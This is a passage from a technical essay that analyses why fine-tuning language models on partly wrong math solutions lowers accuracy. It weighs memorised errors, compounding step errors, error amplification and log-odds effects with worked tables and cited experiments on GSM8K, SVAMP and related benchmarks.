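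A second difficulty is that large networks can memorise mistakes. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy data is also the most accurate on clean data, provided the true label remains the most common one. But the proof applies to the whole distribution, and a network trained on a limited sample can score well on that sample by memorising its errors. In Zhu and colleagues' image experiments, a large network trained end to end became less accurate as they added noise, while a simple classifier that used features from an already trained network lost much less accuracy. Fine-tuning all of a language model's parameters over many passes through the data may be closer to the first case.

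*Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* offers a partial test of this explanation with its corrupted GSM8K solutions. If the right answer had the same lead over wrong answers on every problem, accuracy should change little at first as the share of corrupt solutions rises, then collapse. Instead, it fell steadily. The lead may vary a lot between problems, so that the model switches to a wrong answer on a few more of them with each increase in corruption. But each reported accuracy is also an average over 36 training sets with different kinds of corruption, and the worst set in the whole experiment lowered accuracy by 43.57 points, almost to zero. If accuracy collapsed at different shares of corrupt solutions for different kinds of corruption, the average would also fall steadily.

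If the argument is right, tests with only a few possible answers should also show more harm, because wrong answers are spread across fewer options. The comparison by Zhang and colleagues gives this little support. Filtering raised accuracy by 7.2 points on ARC but by only 0.2 on ANLI, although both tests have only a few possible answers.

### Small errors that add up

Wrong solutions may make a student slightly less reliable at each step. If it makes an error with probability e at every step, and the solution has n steps, its chance of getting everything right is

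accuracy = (1 − e)ⁿ

Suppose training on wrong solutions raises the error rate from 2% to 2.5% per step:

| Steps | Accuracy at 2% (%) | Accuracy at 2.5% (%) | Loss in points | Loss as a share of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 96.04 | 95.06 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 8 | 85.08 | 81.67 | 3.4 | 4% |
| 60 | 29.76 | 21.89 | 7.9 | 26% |
| 200 | 1.76 | 0.63 | 1.1 | 64% |

The drop in accuracy is small in percentage points on short problems and on very long ones. It peaks at about 8.3 points on 44-step problems, which the student solves 41% of the time before the change. But as a share of the original accuracy, the drop keeps growing with problem length.

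An increase of half a point per step is plausible for solutions that are mostly right. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports a check in which two language models graded the steps of solutions with wrong final answers. Qwen3-32B judged the steps correct or mostly correct in 91% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct in 82%. The researchers reviewed 200 verdicts from each model and found mistakes in 3 of Qwen3's and 15 of Qwen2.5's. In Chen and colleagues' larger unfiltered set, 29% of the solutions are wrong. If one step in ten is wrong in each of those solutions, only 2.9% of all the steps in the set are wrong.

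The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that every step is equally hard, and that the student never corrects a mistake. None of these assumptions is quite true. A student that misunderstands a question may get several steps wrong at once, and a reasoning model often checks its work.

On the artificial iGSM problems, the harm rose and then fell with the number of operations, as the formula predicts, but the assumption of equal steps failed badly. Models trained on intact solutions scored 98.8% at 15 operations and 58.0% at 23, which would mean error rates of 0.08% and 2.3% per operation. Each operation was apparently much harder to get right in a longer problem, perhaps because there were more quantities to choose from or because the training problems had at most 15 operations.

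### When errors grow or get corrected

Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analyse mathematically what happens when a model reasons for longer than the solutions it trained on. The model receives data points from a linear relationship and must estimate the coefficients. Its training solutions are the successive estimates of gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an estimate to fit the data better. The model learns to make one such adjustment and repeats it on new problems.

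Depending on how many data points each problem has and how many training steps the model has seen, they find four outcomes. The model can learn the procedure exactly, in which case further reasoning does no harm. Its error can remain bounded. Or its error can grow without limit in one of two ways:

- In error accumulation, each step adds a similar error that nothing corrects. After t steps the total is about t times as large, so the squared error grows as t².
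- In error amplification, each step magnifies the error already there, so it grows exponentially.

If each step adds 1 percentage point to the error, the error reaches 20% after 20 steps. If each step multiplies the error by 1.2, a 1% error grows to about 38% after 20 steps. Students that amplify their mistakes would therefore lose accuracy on long problems faster than the simple formula suggests, while students that correct their mistakes might lose hardly any.

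In Takanami and Pehlevan's model, when each problem has few data points, more training steps can at first increase the error over long reasoning, before the model learns the procedure properly. Errors over long reasoning can therefore come from incomplete training as well as from wrong training data. The training solutions in their theory contain no deliberate mistakes, so it doesn't predict how much harm wrong solutions do.

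### Whether step errors explain the 2024 result

Compounding with the same error rate per step doesn't explain the student's scores in the 2024 experiment. Most SVAMP problems take one or two steps and GSM8K problems take two to eight, so the student should have done much better on the shorter problems. Instead, it scored 74.2% on GSM8K and averaged 73.3% on SVAMP and ASDiv.

The steps in the easier sets must therefore have been harder for this student. If those problems take two steps on average and GSM8K problems take four, the scores imply that the student got 14.4% of steps wrong on the easier sets and 7.2% on GSM8K. One reason could be that SVAMP problems often include a number that the student should ignore.

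What the explanation then predicts depends on how wrong solutions change the error rate:

| Effect of wrong solutions | Loss on two-step problems | Loss on four-step problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each error rate rises by a quarter | 6.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Each error rate rises by half a point | 0.9 points | 1.6 points |

Compounding can produce a larger loss on GSM8K only if training on wrong solutions adds roughly the same number of errors to every step, however hard the step is. If it instead makes every kind of error proportionally more common, the two losses should be about equal. Final scores can't distinguish between these possibilities, but researchers could do so by labelling the first wrong step in each student's solutions and comparing error rates per step.

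### The same damage on a different scale

A change of one percentage point also means something different near 0% or 100% than near 50%. Statisticians often describe a probability p by its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50% and changes faster as p approaches 0 or 1. Language models compute probabilities from raw scores called logits in a similar way, so it's reasonable to suppose that wrong solutions lower the log-odds of success by a fixed amount.

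Suppose they lower it by 0.2 on every problem:

| Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Loss in points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95.0 | 94.0 | 1.0 |
| 50.0 | 45.0 | 5.0 |
| 5.0 | 4.1 | 0.9 |

For small shifts, the loss in accuracy is approximately the shift times p(1 − p), where p is the student's accuracy, so it is greatest at 50% and shrinks towards both ends. A student that scores 95% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one would lose about five times as much accuracy on the hard test from the same underlying damage. This explanation also roughly predicts the small penalties on AIME, where most students solve very few problems.

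The change of scale can't account for the 2024 result by itself, because the student's scores on the easy and hard tests were so similar. Its fall from 74.2% to 71.7% on GSM8K, the harder test, is a shift of about 0.13 in log-odds. The same shift on the easier sets would have lowered the average from 73.3% to about 70.7%, a loss of roughly 2.5 points. The actual loss was 0.3 points. The difference between the expected and actual losses may be due to chance.

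In Chandra and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-2B scored about the same on Countdown (36%) and GSM8K (38%) after training on only correct solutions. With wrong solutions in the training data, its accuracy was 20 points lower on Countdown but 2 points higher on GSM8K. Measured in log-odds, Gemma's loss on Countdown is still more than four times its loss on MATH500.

However, a test's average score can hide large differences between its problems, so the explanation might still hold. Suppose a student has a 50% chance of solving each problem on one test. On another, it has a 99% chance on half the problems and a 1% chance on the rest. Its expected score is 50% on both. Lowering its log-odds of solving each problem by 0.2 reduces its score by 5 points on the first test but only about 0.2 points on the second, where it was nearly certain to solve or fail each problem.

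SVAMP and ASDiv could be like the second test, and GSM8K more like the first. That would also explain why extra correct solutions barely changed scores on the easier sets. Saturation and the log-odds argument would then partly describe the same effect. Researchers could check this by having the student attempt every problem many times and counting how many problems in each set it solves only some of the time.
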